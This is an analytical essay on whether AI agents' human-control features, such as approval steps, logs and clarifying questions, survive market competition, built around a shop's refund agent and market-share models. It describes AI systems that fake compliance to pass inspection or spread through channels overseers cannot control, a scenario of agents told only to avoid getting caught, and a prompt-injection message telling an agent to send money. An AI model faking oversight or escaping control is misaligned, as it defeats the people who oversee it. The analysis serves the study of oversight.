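# Do AI features that keep people in charge survive market competition?

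## What features keep people in charge of an AI system, and how can a market remove them?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks through other software, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent acts, so somebody has to decide how much it may do before a person checks. Human-control features are the parts of an AI product that keep people informed or able to decide, such as permission requests, undo buttons, logs of past actions, and clarifying questions when an instruction is unclear. Most of these features take time, and vendors compete partly on speed and convenience. A product that requires less effort from people may therefore outsell one that requires more, whether or not it serves them better.

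An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $180 coat arrived torn and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and checks the complaint against the shop's policy. In one version of the product, the agent then sends the refund immediately through the payment system. The other version has an approval step, where the agent stops before the payment and no money moves until a clerk has read the complaint and the proposed refund and approved it.

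OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises businesses to start with human oversight, the slower option, for actions such as large refunds, cancelled orders and payments, and to keep it "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The oversight is meant to be temporary, and that may well be right, since dropping it also helps the customer if the agent comes to make fewer mistakes than a human clerk. The worry is that a shop will drop it for some other reason, such as a rival that pays out faster.

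### Information, decisions and dispositions

Some features only give people information. An assistant can cite the pages behind an answer or state how uncertain the answer is. The refund agent can show the clerk which clause of the policy applies, and it can log every payment. An audit trail is a log that lets someone check later what the system did and on whose authority. It doesn't stop a wrong refund when it happens, but the shop can use it to find out in March that the agent refunded the same coat four times in February.

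Other features, such as the approval step, give a person a decision to make. An override lets someone reverse an action or take over, and plan review lets them read the plan before the agent starts. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections before it books anything.

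Developers can also grade these stops by risk. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, recommends that agents read data freely, that one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and that financial transactions face stricter approval. Under that scheme, the agent can look up the coat without asking but needs approval to issue the refund. AWS also describes standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once, such as refunds under $50 for damaged goods, and the agent handles later cases without stopping. A person still decides, but by approving a rule in advance rather than reviewing each refund.

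Dispositions are habits that a developer trains into the model, such as asking when unsure, staying within the task and leaving value judgments to the user, so there is no button for them. A refund agent with good dispositions asks which of two coats the customer means, and does not cancel the customer's loyalty membership along the way. OpenAI requires its models to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the goals an assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. The rule holds even when a step outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concern but should then attempt the fix the user's way.

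Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) were concerned that people may gradually lose control as they delegate more to AI, so in *HumanAgencyBench* they scored 25 language models on six behaviours that support human agency. For each behaviour they ran 500 simulated requests and had another language model grade the replies. In one set, the user leaves out crucial information, and a model scores well if it asks for the missing details. The average score was 24%. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while the four newest scored between 62% and 81%. In another set, the user asks the model to make a major life decision. Anthropic's models averaged 60% for handing the decision back to the user, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%.

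All of those models are now more than a year old, and a single exchange shows little about how people use an assistant. When 468 people graded some of the same replies, their average scores agreed only moderately with the machine grader's. Still, such wide gaps between companies with broadly similar technology suggest that the behavior depends a good deal on how the developer trains the model.

### Effective and nominal control

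An approval button does not necessarily give a clerk control. Control is effective when the person notices errors and can change the outcome. It is nominal when it exists on paper or on screen but rarely changes the outcome.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person overseeing a system must meet, and all four are easy to picture at the clerk's desk:

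- Causal power: pressing "reject" has to stop the payment. The paper's term for choices that only seem to matter, such as a broken stop button, is "pseudo-options".
- Epistemic access: the clerk needs enough knowledge of the case, which means the photograph and the order history as well as the amount.
- Self-control: the clerk must be able to keep paying attention and to act on a decision. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal mind wanders.
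- Fitting intentions: the clerk has to want to catch mistakes. A bonus for clearing the queue pulls the other way.

Sterz and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how well it reduces risk, and treat it as a matter of degree. They also point out that well-meant rules can backfire. If the clerk must file a report after every override, the clerk may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) emphasises that motivation has to last. That is hard for a clerk who handles hundreds of refunds a week.

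Knowledge is probably the hardest condition to meet. A radiologist who can see that a patient breathed during a scan knows that the image will be poor. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that AI systems mostly give no such sign, so people cannot tell when to rely on the output and when to question it. A wrong refund proposal reads just like a right one, so the clerk has no particular reason to refuse it, despite having the right to. People can also lose knowledge as they rely more on AI. In one study the paper cites, financial professionals who did so reported knowing less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided.

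An approval step can also run without a person reviewing anything. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, shows how to make a support agent pause before it cancels an order. The developer adds one setting to the cancellation tool. The agent then stops and saves its state until the shop's application approves or rejects the cancellation, and resumes where it left off. In the sample code, a loop approves every pending item without anyone looking at it. The loop is a placeholder for the developer to replace, but a shop that shipped it unchanged would have an approval step that gave no one control over cancellations. OpenAI also allows "a person or policy" to give the approval. If the policy is a second AI system that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, the product has an automated permission check instead of human review.

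Human control can weaken gradually. Suppose the shop gets 500 refund requests a day and a clerk needs three minutes to review each one. That makes 25 hours of work a day. If only refunds above $100 need approval, and one request in ten is that large, the work falls to two and a half hours. If the manager then pushes the clerk to work faster, and each review drops to ten seconds, the day's approvals take a little over eight minutes. But nobody can read a complaint, open a photograph and check an order in ten seconds.

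Adding more approval steps does not solve this problem. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. This decline in attention after many routine requests is usually called approval fatigue. A shop that sends all 500 refunds to one clerk for approval may catch fewer errors than one that sends 50.

### Four tests of survival

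Since a feature can die in several ways, the question of whether it survives needs splitting up.

| Test | What passing looks like for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Offered | Vendors still sell an agent that can stop before a payment |
| On by default | A shop that changes no settings gets the stop |
| Used | Shops keep the stop switched on and clerks decide the cases |
| Effective | Clerks notice wrong refunds and block them |

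The approval step in OpenAI's toolkit passes the first test but fails the second, because the developer has to add the setting. Anyone can check both results in the documentation. It is harder to find out whether people use the step, because the vendor and the shop hold the records.

Effectiveness is even harder to measure, and the approval rate is a misleading guide to it. A clerk who approves 99 refunds in 100 may not be checking them, or the agent may be right 99 times in 100. To find out which, the shop could add twenty refunds that it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many the clerk stops.

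### Where selection acts

In competitive selection, designs that win more sales, users or profit become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. This selection can act on a control feature in four places.

The most familiar way a market removes these features is through customers' purchases. A shop might compare an agent that settles a complaint in twenty seconds with one that makes the customer wait for a clerk. If the shop buys the faster agent, that agent's vendor grows. OpenAI relies on this mechanism in the *Model Spec*, where it gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude and trusts that those who over-restrict their users "will be less competitive in an open market". It is reasonable to hope that competition will remove pointless restrictions, but the same pressure applies to restrictions that users find tiresome but that protect them or other people.

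Competition among the vendors' clients can also remove the approval step. Suppose every vendor offers the step, but Shop A switches it off and pays refunds at once, while Shop B keeps it on and pays the next morning. As customers move to A, B's manager may switch the step off too, despite preferring to keep the clerk. If B keeps the step, it loses business, and clerks check fewer refunds overall. But losses can favor the shop that keeps the step. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. If enough such messages succeed at A, B may outlast it.

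Selection also happens inside the vendor, when a product team sets defaults. The team sees that clerks approve nearly every refund under $100 and that many shops have raised the approval threshold, so it ships the next version with a higher one. Most shops never change it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the defaults of OpenAI's models as starting points that users and developers can override, and reports that the company has revised the *Model Spec* substantially as it learned about users' preferences and needs. Such a process could just as easily add a confirmation as remove one, depending on what users complain about. Speed already shapes some defaults. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, automatic safety checks run alongside the agent's work unless a developer sets them to finish first.

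Training is the last place where a market can remove these features. Developers collect ratings from people, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and adjust the model so that well-rated answers become more likely. If raters prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, the model will ask fewer questions, even if nobody decided that it should. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may want the immediate answer, but they consider thumbs-up ratings too crude a measure of what benefits people. Their scores do not fall steadily, since clarifying questions became more common in the newest models. Over much the same period, scores for keeping a distance when a user proposes a close personal or professional relationship dropped from around 90% in the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 models. The scores cannot show why these changes happened,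 and ratings are only one possible cause.

A developer can offset the influence of ratings. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has Claude critique and revise its own responses using written principles, "rather than relying solely on human feedback". But the principles also reflect commercial considerations. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary check-ins and clarifying questions on simple tasks among the behaviours that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

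### Whose demand counts

The customer with the torn coat talks to the refund agent, but the shop pays for it. A third party is also involved if the shop is a marketplace that takes the $180 out of the account of the small business that sold the coat.

These three want different controls. An approval step on large refunds protects the shop from paying too much. A wrong refusal costs the customer $180 and costs the shop nothing that day, and the clerk never sees it if only payments need approval. The customer would like refunds granted quickly and a person to review any refusal, while the shop would like a person to review every refund it pays. The vendor's revenue depends on the shop, so the vendor considers the other two only as far as the shop fears losing them.

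Developers' own rules soften this somewhat. OpenAI acknowledges that the goals of a user, such as someone talking to an online shop's customer service chatbot, may differ from those of the business deploying the model, but it gives the business's instructions more authority when the two conflict. Askell and colleagues likewise want Claude to lean towards the paying business, with some protections for users that the business cannot remove. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can go elsewhere, and it should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. Third parties get less protection. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, such as the seller of the coat, but does not represent their interests.

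In other products, the buyer, the user and the person harmed by a mistake may be the same person or different people. A programmer who pays for a coding agent also uses it, loses work if it deletes the wrong files, and can switch to another vendor the same afternoon. In an office, the employer buys the agent, an employee clicks "approve", and a mistake may harm a customer who never sees the approval screen.

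## Why would competition favour systems that defer less?

Some researchers expect firms throughout the economy to face the same pressure that leads a shop to drop its refund clerk. Firms that keep people in charge of their AI systems would lose ground to firms that don't. This requires only that human control costs something and that a rival can avoid the expense.

### The erosion argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding on investments, supply chains and the use of resources. They argue that a firm that insists on strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage against a rival that has handed those decisions to AI, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

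They also describe pressures that would widen the gap over time. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules on wages and safety, while AI systems carry few such costs. A firm that expects to automate a job also has little reason to train people for it. On this reasoning, a shop that plans to replace its clerks within two years won't teach new ones to spot fraudulent complaints. Its clerks then catch fewer errors, which makes replacing them easier to justify.

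The paper's larger claim is that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Its smaller claim, about oversight inside firms, doesn't depend on the larger one. But Kulveit and colleagues predict the smaller one from incentives and don't compare firms with strict and lax oversight to support it.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gets to a similar place through evolutionary theory. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and none of them mentions genes:

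- Variation: individuals differ. Some vendors sell a refund agent that stops before a payment, and others sell one that doesn't.
- Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Next year's agent keeps most of this year's code and default settings, and vendors copy one another.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster. One of the two agents sells better.

If all three hold, the agent that sells better becomes more common. Hendrycks describes where this might lead in a hypothetical story. Overseers at first check an AI system's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the system vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Constraints loosen as well, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it.

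Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. It would easily beat Deep Blue, but it is much harder for people to see how it decides. Developers gave up transparency for performance. This is weaker evidence that they would also give up approval steps, because a program that nobody can inspect can still stop and wait for permission.

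### Selection without intent

Economists worked out much of this logic long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot meaningfully maximise profit, because nobody knows in advance which decision will turn out best. Competition still eliminates firms that make losses and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned their route.

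In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that already used fewer workers now have lower costs than the rest and survive more often, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers for its capital. In much the same way, every AI vendor could sincerely promise to keep its approval step, and approval steps could still become rarer because the vendors that never had one grew faster.

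In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role that heredity plays in biological evolution. Firms cannot tell exactly why a rival succeeded, so they copy whatever the successful firms have in common. If the fastest-growing vendor sells an agent without an approval step, others may drop theirs, even if that vendor actually grew because it charged less. A control feature could disappear this way even if no vendor had ever lost a sale because of it.

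A feature's disappearance doesn't necessarily prove that it wasn't worth having. If competition pushed firms to the most profitable design, a feature that vanished would have been unprofitable, at least for the firms, but Alchian's article gives little support to that premise. Selection can only choose among what firms have actually tried, and a winner need only beat its real rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists nonetheless value the article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, while evolutionary economists hail it as a revival of their approach.

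Luck also affects which vendors succeed. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A vendor that has led its market for years may have a good product, or it may have been lucky.

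### A market-share model

A simple model illustrates how fast selection could work. Suppose that 90% of refund agents have an approval step. Each quarter, their growth factor is a fraction *s* lower than that of agents without one. If *s* is 0.05 and the agents without the step gain 10% more customers in a quarter, the agents with it gain 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Their vendors would see sales rise and might not notice that they were losing market share.

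The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the share of agents with the step divided by the share without it. The odds start at 90/10, or 9, and after *n* quarters they are

odds = 9(1 − *s*)ⁿ

The two designs split the market evenly when the odds reach 1, which happens after ln 9 / −ln(1 − *s*) quarters. That is about 43 quarters (nearly eleven years) at *s* = 0.05 and about 10 quarters (two and a half years) at *s* = 0.2. The true value of *s* depends on how much human control reduces speed and quality, which varies from task to task.

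Now suppose that 30% of buyers refuse any agent without an approval step. They account for 30 of the original 90 percentage points. The other 70% of buyers start out with 60 points' worth of agents that have the step and 10 points' worth that lack it, so their odds start at 6. The overall share with the step is then

share = 0.3 + 0.7 × 6(1 − *s*)ⁿ / (1 + 6(1 − *s*)ⁿ)

| Quarters | *s* = 0.05, no refusers | *s* = 0.05, 30% refuse | *s* = 0.2, no refusers | *s* = 0.2, 30% refuse |
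|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 76% | 78% | 9% | 35% |
| 40 | 54% | 60% | under 1% | 30% |
| 80 | 13% | 36% | under 1% | 30% |

The buyers who refuse stop the decline at 30%, but they slow it only a little. With them in the market, the approval step's share falls to half after 53 quarters instead of 43 at the lower value of *s*, and after 12 instead of 10 at the higher value.

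The share of buyers who refuse systems that defer less can also shrink. If these buyers are shops, they may lose customers to less cautious competitors. If their sales relative to those competitors fell by 2% each quarter, their share of the market would fall from 30% to 16% in ten years. A tax office has no such competitors, so its refusal would last longer. Kulveit and colleagues raise a more distant worry, that if AI replaces most human labour, people will have less income to spend and therefore less power to insist on anything through what they buy.

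The quarter is an arbitrary unit of time. Hendrycks stresses that selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. A vendor that revises its default settings every two weeks could go through ten rounds of selection in five months. Long contracts slow the decline. If only one buyer in four chooses again each quarter, it takes roughly four times as long.

### When the argument fails

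The model assumes that *s* is positive, but for many products it may not be. Suppose a clerk costs the shop $20 an hour and takes three minutes to review a $180 refund for a coat, so each review costs $1. If the clerk catches every wrong refund, the approval step pays for itself when the agent gets more than one refund in 180 wrong. If the clerk catches only half of them, the agent has to be wrong more than once in 90. When the agent is wrong more often than that, the shop makes money from the step, ignoring any customers lost to the delay, and *s* becomes negative. Competition would then favour human control, and at *s* = −0.05 a design with the approval step would grow from 10% of the market to half of it in 45 quarters.

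If the agent improves enough that its error rate drops below one in 180, employing the clerk will cost the shop more than it saves, even if nobody has changed their mind about control. The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people, such as a seller who has to cover a marketplace's wrong refund. And it assumes that the shop knows how many errors its clerk catches, when buyers often cannot judge whether a control feature works.

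AI systems that need human approval and those that don't can both survive in the market, because errors cost some buyers more than others. If each review costs $1, a shop that refunds $15 T-shirts should keep a clerk to approve refunds only if the agent errs more than once in 15 cases. A jeweller that refunds $5,000 necklaces should keep the clerk even if the agent errs only once in 4,000. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases would therefore lose its approval step at the T-shirt shop but keep it at the jeweller's.

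Firms with money to spare can also resist for a while. In Alchian's account, a firm needs only positive profit to survive, not maximum profit. A vendor with a 30% margin could cut the price of its slower agent until customers no longer preferred the faster one. The price cut would bring *s* close to zero but reduce the vendor's profit, so it could last only as long as the owners allowed.

A monopolist has even more freedom. Hendrycks imagines a lab, OpenMind, that dominates AI as Google dominates search, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI system. He considers this optimistic scenario highly improbable, and it works only if the researchers remain trustworthy. Dominance also may not last. Hendrycks recounts that Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but they left anyway as the browser fell behind and more websites failed to work in it.

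A rule that binds every vendor removes the differences between products that selection acts on. If the law requires an approval step before every large payment and the authorities enforce it, no vendor can gain by leaving the step out. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the process, though he calls the degree required unprecedented. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to spend some of those profits on influencing the rules. Even a well-enforced rule may leave vendors free to compete on how quickly a clerk can get through the step, so agents with an approval step could keep 100% of the market while clerks spent only ten seconds on each refund.

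### Unreliable AI and public resistance

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect market forces to keep people in control. They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them because, they write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." In the model's terms, they claim that *s* is negative for most serious uses.

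They don't claim this for every kind of control. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation is lost, so either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or a less safe product wins. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they expect less demanding forms of control to take over, such as periodic audits, actions that people can reverse, and monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. A refund agent built this way might pay at once but keep each payment reversible for a day and send unusual ones to a clerk. Since the customer would hardly wait, *s* would be close to zero. Whether the clerk still had effective control would depend on whether the agent flagged the right cases.

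Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause this difference in success. But by their own account, Cruise fell behind in large part because regulators revoked its licence. So regulators caused part of the difference that the essay credits to the market.

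The essay contrasts the car industry with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms. A car crash is fairly easy to blame on the company that built the car, but researchers still argue about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms people attribute to them, so social media companies lose little when they neglect safety. The essay also lists older industries that competed by cutting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and argues that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs.

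So the prediction should hold best where errors are frequent, visible and expensive for the buyer. It is less convincing for an agent that rarely fails, or whose failures mostly hurt someone else. It may also hold only for a time, because an agent that makes too many errors to run alone this year may be reliable enough next year, which would remove the commercial reason for keeping the clerk.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds the decline of human influence, and leave out feedback that would slow it. People usually resist when a technology displaces them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and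 institutions differ.

This is a fair criticism of any model with a constant *s*. Protest could lead more buyers to refuse products without human control, or it could lead to a law, and each region might end up with its own floor. But these changes might come too late. Jedlička himself allows that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. At *s* = 0.2 and with no committed buyers, agents with an approval step hold 9% of the market after five years. If a backlash then made them grow 20% faster each quarter than their rivals, they would need about three more years to get back to half.

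It is also unclear what the protesters would ask for. Jedlička's examples mostly concern jobs, and workers who fear for their jobs may want less AI rather than AI that asks permission. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to oppose the protesters. Resistance makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't reliably favour approval steps.

### Penalties and the appearance of compliance

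If the market doesn't preserve human control, a government or a large buyer could punish systems that lack it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies when such penalties work. In its mathematical model, an aligned AI system uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed one uses all of them to spread copies of itself. Providing a service is a broader category than asking before acting, but both take resources that competitors can save by not doing them.

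Without penalties, aligned behaviour can still survive in their model if, after a failure, people mainly restore the systems that helped them. Copies of an AI system share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them, after which they need people to restore them. Having helped people is then an advantage, even though helping is a disadvantage the rest of the time. In the best case, where people judge perfectly and the systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours a share of aligned behaviour equal to *p*/*c*. *p* is the chance of a failure in each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment), and *c* is the disadvantage of aligned behaviour. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% disadvantage, the share is 20%. If people restore all systems alike, the share is zero.

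To study penalties, Lo and Zhao set failures and rewards aside. People inspect each system and cut the number of new copies of any that they judge to be self-directed. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of the copies. There are four types of system, and each passes its behaviour on to its copies:

- The self-directed type pays nothing and usually takes the penalty.
- The compliant type really helps people, at a cost of 10%.
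- The display type only appears to help. Keeping up the appearance costs it 15%, and it always passes inspection.
- The escape type pays 20% to spread through channels that the inspectors do not control.

Inspectors misjudge 10% of the self-directed systems and 10% of the compliant ones. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what an unpunished self-directed system would achieve.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing |
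|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

A weak penalty slows the growth of self-directed systems less than compliance would, so they keep their lead. A severe penalty also fails, because inspectors wrongly punish one compliant system in ten but never punish the display type. At a penalty of 0.9, these mistakes take away 9% of the compliant type's growth on top of the 10% it already loses, while the display type loses only 15%. With these numbers, real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

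That range narrows as inspectors make more errors. If ε is the inspectors' error rate and *d* is the cost of display, compliance wins when the penalty is above *c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε) and below (*d* − *c*)/(ε(1 − *c*)), as long as display costs no more than escape. The range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28 if the inspectors err 20% of the time, and no penalty works if they err 30% of the time.

The result also requires faking to cost more than complying, and for approval steps the opposite seems more likely. A vendor can add an "approve" button cheaply, while a shop that wants real checks has to pay clerks to read the complaints. If *d* is smaller than *c*, the upper limit is negative and no penalty can make real compliance the winning strategy. Heavier fines would then produce more control that exists only in name.

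This argument depends mainly on the assumption that a display of oversight always fools inspectors. A shop can easily fool an inspector who counts approval buttons, but it is much harder to fool one who plants wrong refunds in the queue. Faced with that kind of inspection, the shop might find it cheaper to have its clerks actually read the cases.

Other assumptions limit how far the model applies to real markets. Its systems do not plan ahead or change type, and it leaves out the companies that build AI and decide what to copy. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

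They also consider what happens when the restrictions end. Suppose aligned behaviour reduces how much systems multiply by 5% per AI generation, people no longer favour the systems that help them, and failures are rare. After fifty AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones would have fallen to about 8% of its earlier value. People could reverse the decline by rewarding aligned systems again, but those systems would start from a much smaller share, and the longer people waited, the longer the recovery could take.

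## How much speed or quality does human control cost?

In the market-share model, how long the approval step lasts depends on *s*, the growth that agents with the step lose each quarter. A step that takes a few seconds should last much longer than one that takes a working day. But *s* also depends on how the person affects the quality of the work, and people can make it worse as well as better.

### The arithmetic of a fixed review

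Suppose an agent spends 60 minutes on a task and a person then spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. A firm that drops the review finishes in 60 minutes instead of 70, so it works 1.17 times as fast. If a new model does the same task in 6 minutes and the person still needs 10, dropping the review cuts the total from 16 minutes to 6, which is 2.67 times as fast. In general, if the agent takes *m* minutes and the review takes *r*, a firm that drops the review works 1 + *r*/*m* times as fast.

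| Agent's time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.17 times |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.67 times |
| 36 seconds | 10.6 minutes | 36 seconds | 17.7 times |

To keep the gain at 1.17 when the agent becomes ten times faster, the person would have to finish each review in one minute, or review only one task in ten.

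These ratios exaggerate the pressure on some firms. The review takes 10 minutes in every row, so skipping it saves a customer who is waiting for a single result the same 10 minutes each time. An agent can also start its next task while the person reads. One reviewer can keep up with six of the 60-minute agents, so the review delays each result a little but doesn't reduce the number of results. But a 6-minute agent finishes ten tasks an hour and a reviewer can check only six, so one reviewer can't keep up with even one of these agents.

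People who use agents heavily tend to run several at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running simultaneously. Four of the 60-minute agents would need 40 minutes of review per hour, which one person could just about manage. Four of the 6-minute agents would need nearly seven hours of review per hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, similarly predicts that the research tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the bottlenecks.

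A faster agent doesn't make the review a waste of money, though, because the break-even point for the shop's clerk, one wrong refund in 180, doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Speed matters if the delay makes customers leave, and much of that delay may be waiting rather than reviewing. A refund request that arrives just after the clerk goes home can wait until the next morning for a three-minute review.

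### Do people make the results better?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis, pooled more than 300 effect sizes from over 100 experiments on people and AI systems working together. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results.

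This comparison is demanding because a combination can do better than the weaker partner and still fall short of the stronger one. For a shop deciding whether to keep its clerk, the average result matters less than whether the person or the AI system performs better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI system, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI system outperformed people.

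A careful clerk who reviews an AI agent's refunds can easily reduce accuracy if the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose the clerk blocks 60% of wrong refunds but also 4% of correct ones. If the agent gets 200 of 1,000 refunds wrong, the clerk stops 120 mistakes and creates 32 new ones. If a better agent gets only 50 wrong, the same clerk stops 30 mistakes and creates 38. The clerk improves accuracy only when the agent gets more than one in 16 refunds wrong.

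That threshold is much higher than one in 180 because the earlier calculation left out correct refunds that the clerk blocks by mistake. The threshold also applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a customer whose refund the clerk wrongly blocks only has to send another photograph, while a wrongly paid refund loses the shop $180, the clerk is still worth having even when the agent errs less often than once in 16.

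Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that predate today's agents. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates their work using AI agents that find the studies, extract the results and add new experiments as they appear, with little human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52).

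The deficit would grow if AI systems had overtaken people on more of the tasks, but the difference between the two estimates could be chance, since their confidence intervals overlap. There is no sign in the newer evidence that the deficit has gone away. As models improve, human corrections should do harm on more tasks, unless people also get better at knowing when to step in.

Both analyses average over many ways of working together, so they are a poor guide to the effect of any particular approval step. We can also learn little from them about choosing the task, one of the main things people do for an agent, because in an experiment the researchers have usually chosen it already.

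### What people add to the work of agents

Coding agents provide better evidence on that point. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

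Closer control meant more frequent stops. Claude took about eight actions before the person's next message when people made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, compared with about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew the subject got better results. Claude rated each person's expertise at the specific task, so an accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people Claude rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required both a judgment that the person had achieved their aim and hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison controls for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the person's broad occupation.

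Part of the difference came from how people dealt with problems. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. Experts also got more work out of each instruction, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. So in these sessions, directing the AI well doesn't seem to have meant giving up quality for speed.

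The method probably overstates the benefit of expertise. Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was what the person asked Claude to verify. Someone who asks for tests may look more expert and also leave more evidence of success. The study also compares people who know more with people who know less, rather than sessions with and without a person. Anthropic excluded non-interactive sessions, which would have made the second comparison easiest.

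OpenAI's data come closer, because the company tracks whether anyone stepped in. In the six months before its September account, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

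A lab that stopped supervising its agents in October would therefore have lost, or at least had to redo, more than half of those tasks. This large loss helps explain why people are still involved. But the success rate varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

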